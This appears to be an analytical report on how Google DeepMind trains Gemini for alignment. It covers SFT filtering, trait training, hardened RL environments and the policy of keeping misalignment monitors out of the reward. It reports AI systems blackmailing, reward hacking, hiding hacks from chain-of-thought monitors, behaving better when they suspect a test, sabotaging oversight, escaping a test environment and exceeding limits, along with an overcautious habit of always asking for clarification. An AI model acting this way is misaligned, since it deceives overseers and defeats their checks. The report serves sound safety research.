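If SFT is the source of an unwanted behaviour, an obvious remedy is to delete the examples that show it. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Google DeepMind reports that this often works surprisingly poorly. The interpretability team studied three traits that SFT-only Gemini had and other models did not:

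- **Negative emotion:** The researchers repeatedly told the model it was wrong, and an AI grader scored the emotion in its replies from 0 to 10.
- **Date confusion:** The model had to summarise documents dated 2026, and the grader checked whether it doubted that the year was really 2026.
- **Blackmail:** The model had an opportunity to blackmail someone in a scenario the team calls "highly contrived".

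To trace these traits, the team kept the prompts the same and changed the teacher, the model that wrote the responses. It took 10,000 prompts from the SFT data of Olmo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. It then fine-tuned the pretrained Gemini 3 Flash on either the original responses, written by QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1, or new ones from Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.5 or GLM 5.1.

Date confusion and blackmail persisted when Gemini 3.1 Pro was the teacher but not when the team used the original Olmo responses. The results for Kimi and GLM followed the same pattern. Because the prompts were identical, the difference had to come from the responses.

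Negative emotion fell when the team switched from Gemini's usual SFT data to Olmo's prompts, and the choice of teacher made little difference. Something specific to Gemini's SFT data therefore probably encourages negative emotion. Pretraining seems to contribute too, because the pretrained Olmo model showed much less negative emotion than Gemini after both were trained on the same data.

To find the responses that mattered most, the researchers then identified 734 prompts with a response that mentioned a date and 540 with a response that involved roleplay. For each set, they changed only those prompts or the responses to them.

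| Change to the training data | Date confusion (734 prompts with dates) | Blackmail (540 prompts with roleplay) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini's responses for these prompts, Olmo's for the rest | Appears | Appears |
| Olmo's responses for these prompts, Gemini's for the rest | Disappears | Disappears |
| These prompts deleted, Gemini's responses for the rest | Almost unchanged | Almost unchanged |

Replacing the responses worked, but deleting them did not. The date function example illustrates a possible reason. Suppose a teacher model sometimes rewrites failing tests, and developers delete every response in which it does so. The remaining responses may contain smaller shortcuts, such as skipping a slow test, and the new model could still learn to cheat from these. If the developers instead replace the responses that rewrite tests with honest ones, the new model learns what to do when a test fails.

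Google DeepMind considered seven explanations for the failure of filtering. Its experiments count against several of them, at least for date confusion and blackmail.

| Explanation | Evidence from date confusion and blackmail |
|---|---|
| The filter misses mild examples, and the model generalises from them | Still possible |
| Responses carry traits in unrelated content, which happens when teacher and student start from the same initial state ("subliminal learning") | Unlikely, because the teacher and student started from different states |
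| SFT tells the model that it is Gemini, so it adopts what it read about Gemini in pretraining | Unlikely in a simple form, because the three traits behaved differently |
| The remaining responses still suggest the kind of assistant that would have the trait | Still possible, with mild support |
| The SFT prompts don't cover the tested situation, so the model falls back on pretraining | Unlikely, because the traits survived on Olmo's prompts |
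| The choice of prompts itself teaches the behaviour | Unlikely, for the same reason |
| Pretraining fixes the trait whatever the SFT data | Unlikely, because other responses removed the traits |

The mild support comes from random mixtures of Gemini's and Olmo's responses. Date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini responses, as it might if each response made a Gemini-like character slightly more plausible. Blackmail took fewer Gemini responses, and its results were noisier.

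Blackmail was also easy to bring back by accident. The team found 89 prompts from a safety dataset, less than 1 per cent of the total, that Gemini or the Olmo teacher had refused. Training on Gemini's responses to these prompts increased blackmail, even though developers usually want models to refuse them.

The researchers think that Gemini blackmails mainly because it tends to roleplay, and that SFT passes this tendency on. The score may therefore exaggerate how far Gemini has harmful aims of its own, but a model acting out a harmful role could still do damage if it had access to real email. After training on Olmo's responses, Gemini noticed the opportunity to blackmail only slightly less often, and it was the least likely of the tested models to take it, so missed opportunities don't fully explain why it stopped blackmailing.

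These results also complicate the finding that SFT matters more than RL. Google DeepMind notes that developers could give a teacher a desired behaviour through RL and then pass it on through SFT. If an earlier Gemini model that had been through RL wrote part of the production SFT mixture, some of the influence attributed to SFT would have come from that model's RL. Readers of the original post asked how broadly the team defined SFT and whether it had used exactly the same data and settings as production. The post doesn't specify either.

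The claim that SFT shapes Gemini's safety behaviour is graded "tested on Gemini in research". The evidence is stronger than for debate or MONA, because the team compared its research models with two production models and used the mixture Google trains Gemini on. But it supports a major role for SFT more clearly than it rules out a role for RL.

### Training positive traits into Gemini 3 Flash

Developers can also add good examples instead of removing bad ones. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes how Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried to give Gemini 3 Flash principles that would guide it in situations very different from its training. The robust training in the 2025 proposals has the same aim.

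The team used two kinds of artificial data. The first was a set of documents describing a world in which Gemini already has the desired traits, written as forum threads, blog posts, emails and research papers. The model read these in midtraining, a stage between pretraining and SFT. The second was a set of conversations for SFT in which the assistant shows the traits. The team produced the conversations in six steps:

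1. It wrote a short list of positive traits and split it into parts.
2. Gemini 3.1 Pro invented a situation in which one of the traits mattered and turned it into a user's message. A critique stage checked that the situation was realistic and would bring out the trait.
3. Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the message with the trait included in its instructions.
4. In a separate conversation, Gemini 3.1 Pro revised the answer to fit the trait better without sounding forced.
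5. An AI grader removed unrealistic or poor answers, and a similarity check removed near-duplicate prompts.
6. The team deleted the instructions about the trait and trained Gemini 3 Flash on the conversations, usually mixed with ordinary SFT data.

For an invented trait such as "admits when work is unfinished", a user might write: "I've told my manager the date function is fixed, but one test still fails. Can you make it pass before the demo?" A good answer would repair the function or say that it still has a fault. A midtraining document for the same trait might be a forum thread where a programmer describes how Gemini refused to alter a test and explains why.

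The training conversations contained a single request, usually for difficult advice. The team deliberately chose four tests that differed from them:

| Test | Situation | Main difference from training |
|---|---|---|
| Delusion validation | The model plays a therapist, and another model plays a client whose delusions escalate | Sustained pressure over many turns |
| ODCV | The model can achieve its objective by breaking a rule | Tool use and a conflict between ethics and performance |
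| Agentic misalignment | The model handles email and faces a conflict with its goal or a threat to its autonomy | Tool use over several turns |
| Audit agents | Another model spends five turns trying to make it violate a trait | Pressure that adapts to each answer |

SFT on the artificial conversations improved results on all four tests, by amounts ranging from mild to significant. Midtraining improved most of them and often added to the benefit of SFT. These gains are good evidence that the traits extended beyond the situations in the training data. The audit result is somewhat weaker evidence, because the team also used the auditing agent to improve its method.

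Midtraining was better than SFT alone at teaching the model to name the traits when asked about its values. But the first midtrained models did not reliably act on the traits they named. A model's description of its own values is therefore poor evidence that training has changed its behaviour.

The researchers also tried replacing SFT with a form of preference training on pairs of good and bad responses. The results were sometimes slightly better, but the training was harder to keep stable, and they decided it wasn't worth using.

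A commenter on the post worried that a model might learn to talk about being well behaved while acting otherwise, and suggested combining trait training with heavy RL towards other goals. Two of the four tests partly address the worry because they examine what the model does with tools. Google DeepMind reports no test of whether the traits survive RL. They may, because RL appeared to change little in the comparison of SFT-only and production models, but *Value Drifts* found that strong signals in later training overrode the values from SFT.

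### Unwanted habits and lost abilities

One of the traits was "appropriate agency". The team wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so they produced examples of Gemini doing this. Each example was reasonable, but together they taught the model to ask for clarification all the time, even when the question was "What is 1+1?".

The researchers explain that a model trained almost entirely on examples of "if X, then Y" can do well by learning "always do Y". In this case, the model was trained to ask the user a question when a request was unclear, but the training data contained too few clear requests that deserved a direct answer.

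To find such patterns before training, the team had a language model scan batches of examples for recurring habits, merged the habits that appeared in more than one scan, and counted them in a larger sample. When the team removed examples with one common pattern, opening with a direct verdict on what the user had said, the share of answers that opened this way fell from 52 to 41 per cent. Removing examples with emotionally validating openings reduced the share of such answers from 26 to 20 per cent. Much of the behaviour remained after the examples were removed, as with date confusion and blackmail.

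Neither filter made much difference to scores on the delusion test, and all the models with artificial SFT data did much better on it than the baseline. So artificial data can give a model habits that don't show up in a safety score.

The team spent many weeks of full-time work on midtraining without good results and frequently saw "severe capability regressions". When it trained an already fine-tuned model on artificial data alone, strange breakdowns in behaviour were much more likely.

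Losing abilities can make a model look safer. Google DeepMind explains that the artificial conversations contained no tool use, so some models became worse at using tools. In the ODCV test, a model that can no longer use a tool may give a made-up reason for not using it, which a grader could mistake for a principled refusal to break a rule.

Mixing in ordinary SFT data reduced these problems. The researchers also think it helped to start midtraining from a pretrained model, which had no chat skills to lose. Finding a successful recipe took considerable staff time. In the final results, general chat quality and performance on agentic coding tasks were mostly unchanged. Google DeepMind doesn't report separate results for other abilities, such as work with images or long documents.

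### Deep Alignment and released models

Google DeepMind's Deep Alignment effort aims to bring this kind of work into Gemini. Shah and Farquhar say its members look for projects likely to carry over to future AI systems, then work with the Gemini teams to put them into production. Shah and Farquhar list the three June posts as examples of the effort's work on post-training.

Deep Alignment is a change for Google DeepMind's AGI safety researchers, who had avoided working on Gemini's day-to-day priorities. Shah and Farquhar now think current models may be similar enough to future AI systems that do research for progress on current models to transfer. They also want to prepare for the possibility that near-future Gemini models will drive AI research and so need to be aligned.

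Shah and Farquhar don't name a Gemini release that contains trait training. In *We're hiring! (July 2026)*, Farquhar and Shah (2026) call Deep Alignment "relatively new" and expect their team to put a growing share of its effort into implementing Deep Alignment's research. In June, the interpretability team wrote that it planned to try to change Gemini's behaviour through SFT. These statements of intent make later use more likely but don't confirm it.

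Google's documents on Gemini 4 Argon, released in the autumn, don't settle whether supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is a source of the model's alignment. Google's 217-page safety report has about one page on model training. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) lists the methods described there as dataset filtering, monitoring during pretraining, post-training data, SFT and RL, and complains that Google keeps the details vague. The SFT data could include conversations designed to teach positive traits, but the list doesn't show whether it does. Anthropic, by contrast, describes using artificial documents, SFT and RL to align its Claude models.

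Trait training is graded "tested on Gemini in research", based on the experiments with Gemini 3 Flash. Whether any released Gemini model uses it is "not disclosed".

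## Gemini 4: hardened environments, trained boundaries and monitors kept out of the reward

Google's documents on earlier Gemini models describe safety training mostly in terms of content rules and helpfulness. Its October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon also covers the model's own misbehaviour.

Google has disclosed three practices that affect what Argon learned. It repairs training environments so that cheating earns no reward, trains the model to respect limits and admit failure, and keeps the verdicts of its misalignment monitors out of the reward.

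### Repairing the training environments

A training environment consists of the instructions, files and tools a model has while it practises a task in RL, plus the program that scores the result. For the failing date function, the environment would contain the faulty code, the test and a script that awards a point when the test passes. If the model can edit the test, RL will reinforce any attempt that makes the test pass by changing it.

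According to Zvi Mowshowitz, Google scans its training environments for weaknesses and hardens them. In the date function example, the scoring script could restore the original test before running it, or use extra tests that the model can't see, so that rewriting the test would earn no reward.

Impossible tasks can do more harm than badly guarded ones. Suppose a test mistakenly expects 30 February to be a valid date. An honest fix would always score zero, so RL could reinforce only cheating. Developers have to correct the test or drop the task. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* links this problem to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. After the attack, it appeared that many training tasks were malformed or impossible.

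Cheating learned in one environment can also spread to others. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, Yudelson and Ivanov trained two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on varied coding environments that rewarded cheating. Both models reliably learned to cheat, and also cheated in environments with a different structure. After training, GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning.

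An Anthropic experiment suggests that the damage is limited. According to Astral Codex Ten, in August 2026 Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst environments they could find. The model cheated freely on graded tasks, but it was no worse than the ordinary model at refusing to help with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It complied with such requests only when the prompt mentioned grading and a grader was clearly visible. Repairing environments therefore probably matters most for graded work with tools, and the evidence that it improves a model's conduct elsewhere is weaker.

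Google lists this work under "AI Control", its second line of defence. Mowshowitz considers it just as much a part of alignment, because a vulnerable environment is the easiest way to reinforce misaligned behaviour. His view better fits the definition of a training-time defence, since repairing an environment changes what the model learns.

Hardening a sandbox is a different measure. A sandbox is an isolated computer system meant to stop an agent from reaching anything outside it. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet* reports that when Google announced Argon on 30 September, it named sandbox hardening as one of four areas for stronger safeguards. The other three were misuse, prompt injection and monitoring for misalignment. A stronger sandbox limits what a misbehaving agent can reach, but it affects training only if the agent could have raised its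 score by getting out.

### Training the model to respect limits

Google made Argon widely available in mid-October, when *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) presented the company's approach to the model's safety. Punto Informatico, an Italian technology site, reports that Google trained Argon to respect "system boundaries", report negative results honestly and stop to ask for human confirmation.

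Suppose the date function fails because of a fault in a calendar library that other teams use, and the programmer has allowed the model to edit only one folder. A model that had learned these behaviours would leave the library alone, report that the test still fails and ask whether it may propose a change. A model trained only to make tests pass might edit the library or the test.

How well boundary training works depends on the RL environments. If Google taught the model to admit failure and then trained it with RL on impossible tasks that rewarded only a pass, the RL would work against the earlier training. Giving some reward for honestly reporting failure would reinforce that training. Google hasn't disclosed whether its environments do this, or whether it taught the boundaries through SFT, RL or both.

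Google apparently continued in this direction with Gemini 4 Carbon. Help Net Security reports that Google trained Carbon to handle high-pressure situations. Carbon also explains its limitations, points out missing information and checks sources for discrepancies before it acts on unclear instructions.

### Why Google avoids training against its monitors

While Argon works, monitors read its actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts. The monitors send alerts to a dedicated response team. According to Punto Informatico, the system is also designed to block violations before they happen. Google calls chain-of-thought monitoring one of its most effective techniques.

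Google uses monitor alerts to find environments that need repair, but otherwise keeps them out of training, so an alert does not lower the reward. In a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, Google writes that "we avoid training directly against our monitors", and that it also avoids using their output as a training signal.

An invented version of the date function task shows why. An honest fix works half the time, while rewriting the test always works. The monitor detects the rewriting only if the model mentions it in its reasoning, and an alert cancels the reward.

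| What the model does | Average reward from the test alone | With the monitor's penalty | With the environment repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attempts an honest repair | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Plans in writing to change the test, then does it | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Changes the test without mentioning it | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With the penalty, cheating that the monitor misses earns the most reward. Training would make the alerts stop while the cheating continued, leaving Google without a warning. The repair removes the reward for both detected and undetected cheating.

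OpenAI had observed this effect in its own models. Its *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) reports that penalising "bad thoughts" did not stop most misbehaviour and led models to hide their intentions. OpenAI recommended that developers avoid putting strong training pressure on the chain of thought. It suggested that companies wanting to show users a cleaner version have a separate model summarise the reasoning.

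Google reports similar evidence in a passage of the Argon report quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026). The company analysed a small existing training run, not part of any production model, that had put direct training pressure on the reasoning. Over the run, features of the solutions associated with reward hacking became 26 per cent more common in relative terms, while words about hacking became 61 per cent less common. The share of hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

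A monitor that relied only on such mentions could have caught at most 88.8 per cent of the hacks at the start of the run and 63.6 per cent at the end. In a comparable run after Google hid the model's thoughts, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure caused the decline in mentions, although it rests on one small run and a similar one rather than on repeated trials.

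### When rewarding the reasoning is safe

Not all training on the chain of thought should have this effect. Google DeepMind's *Aligned, Orthogonal or In-conflict: When can we safely optimize Chain-of-Thought?* offers a way to predict the result before training. It divides the reward into one part that depends on the final output and another that depends on the reasoning, then examines how the two interact.

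| Relation between the two rewards | Example with the date function | Predicted effect on monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| Aligned | The reasoning earns credit for working through leap years, which also helps the code | Easier |
| Orthogonal | The reasoning earns credit for British spelling, which makes no difference to the code | No change |
| In conflict | The reasoning loses credit for mentioning a change to the test, while the change itself earns reward | Harder |

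In the last case, the model can earn both rewards only by not disclosing what it does. When the researchers trained language models in environments they had classified in advance, conflicting rewards did make the reasoning harder to monitor. The models also had difficulty learning to satisfy both rewards at once.

The framework helps explain why repairing environments and protecting monitors complement each other. A penalty for thinking about cheating conflicts with the output reward only while cheating increases that reward. Once Google repairs the date function environment, the model gains nothing by hiding a plan to alter the test.

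Google's rule is stricter than the framework requires, because it also excludes monitor signals that might be harmless. This is a sensible precaution when nobody knows which environments still contain a weakness, but Google gives up an easy source of feedback on misbehaviour that the monitors can already detect.

### Where the rule can fail

Training can change the reasoning even when the reward depends only on the final output. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that, in small artificial environments, a model penalised for mentioning its cheating in its output also stopped mentioning it in its reasoning. Google trains Gemini's outputs with critics and reward models, so this spillover could still happen under its rule.

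Repairing environments in response to alerts could also introduce a mild bias. If the monitors mostly catch weaknesses that models discuss openly, Google will repair those first, and RL will keep rewarding the ones that models exploit without mentioning them. Mowshowitz thinks practices like Google's haven't so far applied enough pressure to damage monitoring noticeably, but that indirect pressure may still be one reason monitoring is getting harder.

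Companies can break such a rule by accident. According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT*, a technical error at Anthropic exposed about 8 per cent of chains of thought to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 and went unnoticed for a long time. OpenAI disclosed that graders had also seen the reasoning in some of its RL training. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, a Redwood researcher mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis, which included evidence that the exposure had not damaged monitoring. These cases make it more important for Google to check that its training system follows its stated policy.

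Even perfect compliance would only remove an incentive to hide, and models would still be able to do it. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro can control the content of its reasoning better than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the relevant benchmark didn't yet exist. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often evade a chain-of-thought monitor when it has a reason to, but that doing so hurts its performance on hard tasks. This provides some protection, since models most need written reasoning when the work is difficult.

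The reasoning can also mislead a monitor. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which one OpenAI model checked another's records for violations. The monitor missed 19 per cent of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51 per cent when it also saw the full reasoning. The institute warned that models from one family may share blind spots. Google uses both action monitors and chain-of-thought monitors, which could reduce this risk if the two judge separately.

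### Which practices come from the 2025 proposals

Boundary training is the closest match to the 2025 agenda. Shah and colleagues proposed safer design patterns that included training models to keep users informed and to cooperate when people correct them. Reporting failures and stopping for confirmation are practical versions of this. If Google's description is accurate, part of the agenda shaped a released Gemini model.

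Repairing environments helps prevent specification gaming, an aim of the 2025 paper, by a more ordinary method than the paper's main proposals. It removes the opportunity to cheat without changing the judge, whereas amplified oversight improves the judge so that it recognises cheating. Repairs can't solve the harder problem of work that no program can score, such as the legal contract of several thousand pages. They also can't replace MONA, which targets hacks that developers haven't noticed.

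The rule that keeps monitors out of the reward applies advice from the 2025 paper that developers should check a model with methods they didn't use to train it. But the rule is in some tension with the same paper's "virtuous cycle" of monitoring and retraining. The practice Google now describes is a more cautious version of that cycle, in which monitors still help to improve later training, but only through the environments.

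| Practice | Relation to the 2025 proposals | Evidence that it applies to Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Scanning and repairing training environments | Addition that serves the same aim | Stated for a named model |
| Training to respect boundaries, report failures and ask for confirmation | Match with the safer design patterns | Stated for a named model |
| Keeping monitor output out of the reward | Addition based on a 2025 principle | Stated for a named model |

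The first and third grades are based on passages of the Argon report that Mowshowitz describes or quotes, and the second is based on Punto Informatico's account of Google's statements. Google words its rule about keeping monitors out of the reward as a standing practice, so it probably covers other recent models too.

### Cheating and overreach in Google's tests

Google reports that Argon overreaches less than earlier models, where overreach includes pressing ahead with a task that can't be done. Mowshowitz considers the model "relatively aligned" on everyday measures, but he criticises Google for comparing Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and with Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always comes out ahead. He finds this clearest in the sycophancy results.

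More exact figures exist for Carbon. Help Net Security relays these results from Google:

| Measure | Result for Carbon |
|---|---|
| Successful cheating on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0% |
| Attempted cheating on Terminal-Bench 4.0 | 0.4% |
| Alerts about serious misaligned behaviour during coding work with Google's teams | Down almost 80% |
| Actions beyond the scope of the task | Down 26% |
| "Under-service" | Down 29% |
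| Unsupported claims in internal tests | About half as many as Argon |

Terminal-Bench tests how well AI agents carry out tasks through a computer's command line. An attempt rate of 0.4 per cent means that Carbon tried to cheat about once in 250 runs. The attempt rate is a better measure of the model's inclination to cheat than the success rate, because closing a loophole in the benchmark would reduce successful cheating even if the model stayed the same.

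The observed rate of zero also has a margin of error. If Carbon had completed 300 runs without a successful cheat, for example, a true rate of 1 per cent would still be just about consistent with that result.

The scope figures are less dramatic, but Carbon improved on both measures: it took 26 per cent fewer out-of-scope actions and had less "under-service", which presumably means doing less than the user asked. The second figure matters because a model could avoid exceeding its task by doing very little, but this would increase under-service. Even after the improvement, about three-quarters of the out-of-scope actions remain.

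The fall in serious alerts comes from real coding work, so it may be the most relevant result for users. Its meaning depends on the monitors staying the same, on Carbon doing work similar to its predecessor's, and on Google's rule of keeping monitors out of the reward. If training had rewarded Carbon for avoiding alerts, a fall of 80 per cent could have meant that it had learned to avoid detection.

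### Why better scores don't identify the cause

Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said in a statement published by Help Net Security that Carbon shows "reduced misalignment and fabrication rates" in live coding. Google may have achieved this by repairing more environments, improving the boundary training or choosing better examples for SFT. Greater ability could also reduce cheating without any safety training, since a model that can repair the date function has less to gain from altering the test.

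Google DeepMind found that pretraining and SFT produce most of Gemini's safety properties, so crediting RL is especially risky, although the finding may not extend to Gemini 4. To measure the effect of environment repair, Google would have to train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with the weaknesses left in, and compare how often each cheats on new tasks. Boundary training would need a similar comparison.

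A model's awareness of being tested creates a separate problem. Mowshowitz reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that evidence on how much this changes its behaviour is mixed. In one case he quotes, Argon decided against hijacking a compiler (a program that turns code into a form computers can run) because it would "become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". The decision was right, but a model with that motive might decide differently if it thought nobody was watching.

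The size of the problem depends on how much more often a model suspects a test during an evaluation than in real use. In a November 2026 study of six OpenAI models, described by Exame, the models wrote that they suspected they were being evaluated in 57 to 83.7 per cent of attempts at one test, depending on the model. In real use of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the range was 4.6 to 23.5 per cent.

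Suppose a model cheats in 0.4 per cent of tasks when it suspects a test and in 4 per cent when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 80 per cent of evaluation tasks and 10 per cent of real ones, its cheating rate is

0.8 × 0.4% + 0.2 × 4% = 1.12% in the evaluation

0.1 × 0.4% + 0.9 × 4% = 3.64% in real use

The evaluation would understate the real rate by a factor of more than three, even though every individual result was correct.

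Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Google DeepMind examined whether Gemini coding agents would sabotage the safeguards meant to oversee them, using simulated environments and tasks based on its own research code. A reader's comment on the post cites the finding that awareness of a test made the models act more safely in some cases and less safely in others. One model treated the situation as "a test of my deception capabilities that I should pass". Removing phrases such as "sandboxed environment" from the prompt reduced sabotage. A model may therefore score badly because it misunderstands the task, or well because it is cautious when observed.

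### Outside tests and incidents

Evidence from outside Google's evaluations is less favourable. The Wall Street Journal reported in September that Gemini models had escaped a test environment and hacked three companies, according to Engadget's *Google's first Gemini 4 model is 'Argon'*. The AI safety company Andon Labs found that Argon behaved dishonestly while running a simulated business, as the Russian technology site ixbt.com reported in *Новую ИИ-модель Google Gemini 4 Argon раскритиковали в первый же день* (2026). In late October, agents based on Argon repeatedly exceeded their limits in a test by Trajectory Labs, according to Punto Informatico.

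The September report covered Gemini models in general and came out before Argon's release, so it isn't evidence that Argon's training failed. The other two cases involve Argon itself and concern honesty and respect for boundaries, which Google says it trained for. They show that the training doesn't work in every situation, but not how often it fails in ordinary use. Both are compatible with Google's finding that Argon overreaches less than its predecessors, since a model can improve on average and still break its limits under unusual pressure.

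## Competitiveness costs and other explanations of the gap

Google has tested debate, MONA and trait training on Gemini, but it hasn't said that it used any of them to train a released model. By contrast, it has described adversarial training against prompt injection for Gemini 2.5 and boundary training for Gemini 4 Argon. Five explanations could account for the difference. Debate, MONA and trait training may make Gemini less competitive, be too hard to fit into its training, or be too immature. Google may also use them without saying so, or it may have judged that its models didn't need them yet.

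More than one of these explanations can be true, and different ones may apply to different defences. The table separates what Google or its staff have said from what readers have to infer.

| Explanation | Direct evidence | Still inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | Google's researchers expect some defences to reduce performance, and report heavy use of staff time | That cost kept a particular defence out of Gemini |
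| Difficult integration | The head of the safety team describes the problem | Which defences it delayed |
| Immature methods | The researchers say so about MONA and debate | Whether this is still the main obstacle |
| Non-disclosure | The safety team says that much of its work is unpublished | That the unpublished work includes training defences in released models |
| No perceived need | Google accepted the misalignment risk of Gemini 3 Pro because of the model's limited abilities | That this is why it left out training defences |

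### What a defence can cost

A defence can make a model less capable, use more computing power, take up staff time or delay a release. The evidence for these effects varies a great deal.

Shah and colleagues expect the largest loss of capability from agents that deliberately optimise less. One such agent, a "quantilizer", picks at random from the few per cent of actions with the highest expected reward. Suppose a model has 100 ways to deal with the failing date function, and the highest-scoring one is to rewrite the test. An ordinary optimiser would always rewrite the test. A quantilizer that picks from the top ten would do so only a tenth of the time, but it would also choose the best honest repair only a tenth of the time. Shah and colleagues don't expect the method's benefits to justify the lost capability.

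Other defences have narrower drawbacks. Agents trained with MONA miss good plans that the overseer can't recognise. Removing text about misaligned AI from pretraining could make a model worse at helping with alignment research, so Shah and colleagues suggest training a separate variant for that work, with stronger safety measures. Training an agent to check in with its user has little downside while agents are unreliable, because users need to supervise them anyway. The downside grows as agents improve and users would rather leave them alone. The small initial downside may be one reason Google adopted boundary training before proposals with larger drawbacks.

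The clearest trade-off in Gemini's results concerns content safety. In spring 2025, Google reported that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than 2.0 Flash on two automated safety measures, by 4.1 per cent for answers to text and 9.6 per cent for answers about images. Google said that following instructions on sensitive topics can conflict with its safety policies. Figures in the June technical report imply a similar decline for English text, about 4.5 points, but only about 1 point for images. Part of the earlier decline for images may therefore have been specific to the preview or the test.

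Google thus released a model that had become more helpful and less compliant with its content policies. The release shows that Google accepts some trade-offs between safety and usefulness, but it is weak evidence about misalignment defences because most policy violations are misuse. With misalignment, usefulness and safety often require the same behaviour. For example, a programmer who wants a working date function gains nothing if the model rewrites the test instead of fixing the function.

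Computing power is a more general constraint. Shah and colleagues assume a fixed supervision budget that covers both human raters and AI graders. They expect amplified oversight to be too expensive to apply to every action a model takes in training. Cheaper AI judges would handle most cases and leave the uncertain ones to amplified oversight. Debate's cost per example therefore doesn't rule it out for Gemini, because it could be used on a small share of training examples.

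Shah and colleagues also think the huge cost of pretraining has probably discouraged alignment research at that stage. Yet Google lists conditional pretraining among the safety measures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro, so it has been willing to intervene during pretraining.

The evidence on staff time is more direct. Google DeepMind needed considerable time to find a trait training recipe that left the model's measured abilities mostly intact, and this time is the main known drawback of trait training.

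The evidence that release speed explains the gap is circumstantial. Shah and colleagues warn that competitive pressure could cause a race to the bottom on safety, and that one developer's restraint may achieve little if a less cautious rival races ahead. In its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Google says it aims to balance safety with innovation. For models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, it considers security above a certain level probably unwarranted, partly because of "the resulting costs to innovation". That passage is about preventing model theft, but it shows that Google openly weighs safeguards against the pace of development. Google has not said that it left out a training defence to release a model sooner.

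### Anthropic as a test of the cost explanation

Anthropic competes with Google and has published more about how it trains its models to behave well. *Teaching Claude why* (2026) describes training Claude on the reasons behind good conduct. In the date function example, such training would teach the model to leave the test alone and explain why altering it would mislead the programmer. Google DeepMind's trait training has a similar aim.

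There is little sign that Anthropic's models have fallen behind, as they should have if this kind of training greatly reduced a model's abilities. Mowshowitz calls Argon a substantial advance for Google but writes that it doesn't tempt him to use it over the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This is only one user's judgement, but it is hard to reconcile with a severe loss of ability.

The comparison can't show that the training had no downside. The training might have made Claude slightly worse, while other strengths kept it competitive. A competitive product also doesn't show how much computing power or staff time went into it, and Anthropic may have been willing to spend more.

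The Anthropic case therefore weakens one version of the competitiveness explanation, that Google must choose between trait training and a competitive model. It is much less relevant to debate or MONA, which change how RL rewards a model and could affect its competitiveness quite differently.

### Fitting a defence into Gemini

A defence that takes few resources can still be hard to add to a product. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, argued this in an interview with Robert Wiblin for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recorded in December 2025. Google has to produce a single set of model weights that meets perhaps 100 requirements at once, such as following instructions, working in many languages and running quickly. A change meant to improve safety can have "random downstream knock-on effects" on any of the other requirements.

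An invented calculation shows how quickly this becomes a problem. Suppose a new defence has only a 2 per cent chance of harming each of 100 requirements, and the risks are independent. The chance that it harms none of them is

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

So the chance of at least one unwelcome side effect would be 87 per cent. Someone would have to find it, trace it to the defence and fix it without disturbing anything else. The constant clarifying questions that Gemini learned from trait training were one such side effect.

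Shah told Wiblin that many changes could improve safety, but that Google can make only a few at a time. He thinks AI companies do care, but he advises outsiders to treat them as apathetic rather than hostile, and to spell out exactly what to do and why it won't damage anything else. His team had come to need people who could get an obvious improvement into the product more than people who could devise an ideal one.

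Shah says filters outside the model are easier to update because Google can aim them at specific problems without changing the weights. This could explain why monitoring has advanced faster than debate or MONA. But safeguards outside the weights can still be hard to implement. Shah and Farquhar say the probes that detect misuse from Gemini's internal activations are a complex change because they affect many parts of the infrastructure.

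The safety team's own choices also contributed to the gap. Shah and Farquhar write that the team used to avoid working on Gemini's current priorities because such work took a great deal of effort and the problems seemed poor analogies for future risks. It focused instead on conceptual approaches that might scale to superhuman AI. As a result, some of Google's most ambitious alignment ideas came from people who had chosen not to work closely on the production model.

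Shah's account is the best direct evidence for any of the five explanations, because he is responsible for getting this kind of work into Gemini. But he is describing his own employer, and an engineering obstacle is a more comfortable explanation than a lack of commitment. He doesn't say that integration problems blocked debate, MONA or any other particular defence. If he is right, the gap should narrow as the Deep Alignment effort brings more projects into production.

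### Immature methods

Some of the 2025 proposals were not ready for a production model. Shah and colleagues wrote that most methods for limiting optimisation had not been tested in frontier AI systems, with MONA as the notable exception. They called for more experiments to find out whether these methods "can be made competitive". MONA's inventors advised against using it on early 2025 systems.

Debate also had practical problems. It requires RL over several turns in a game with an enormous number of possible strategies. The judge has a harder job than an ordinary rater because it must weigh opposing arguments, and Shah and colleagues thought AI judges might need considerable extra training. Researchers also struggled to find test tasks that were too hard for ordinary human feedback to work well but easy enough for current models to debate usefully.

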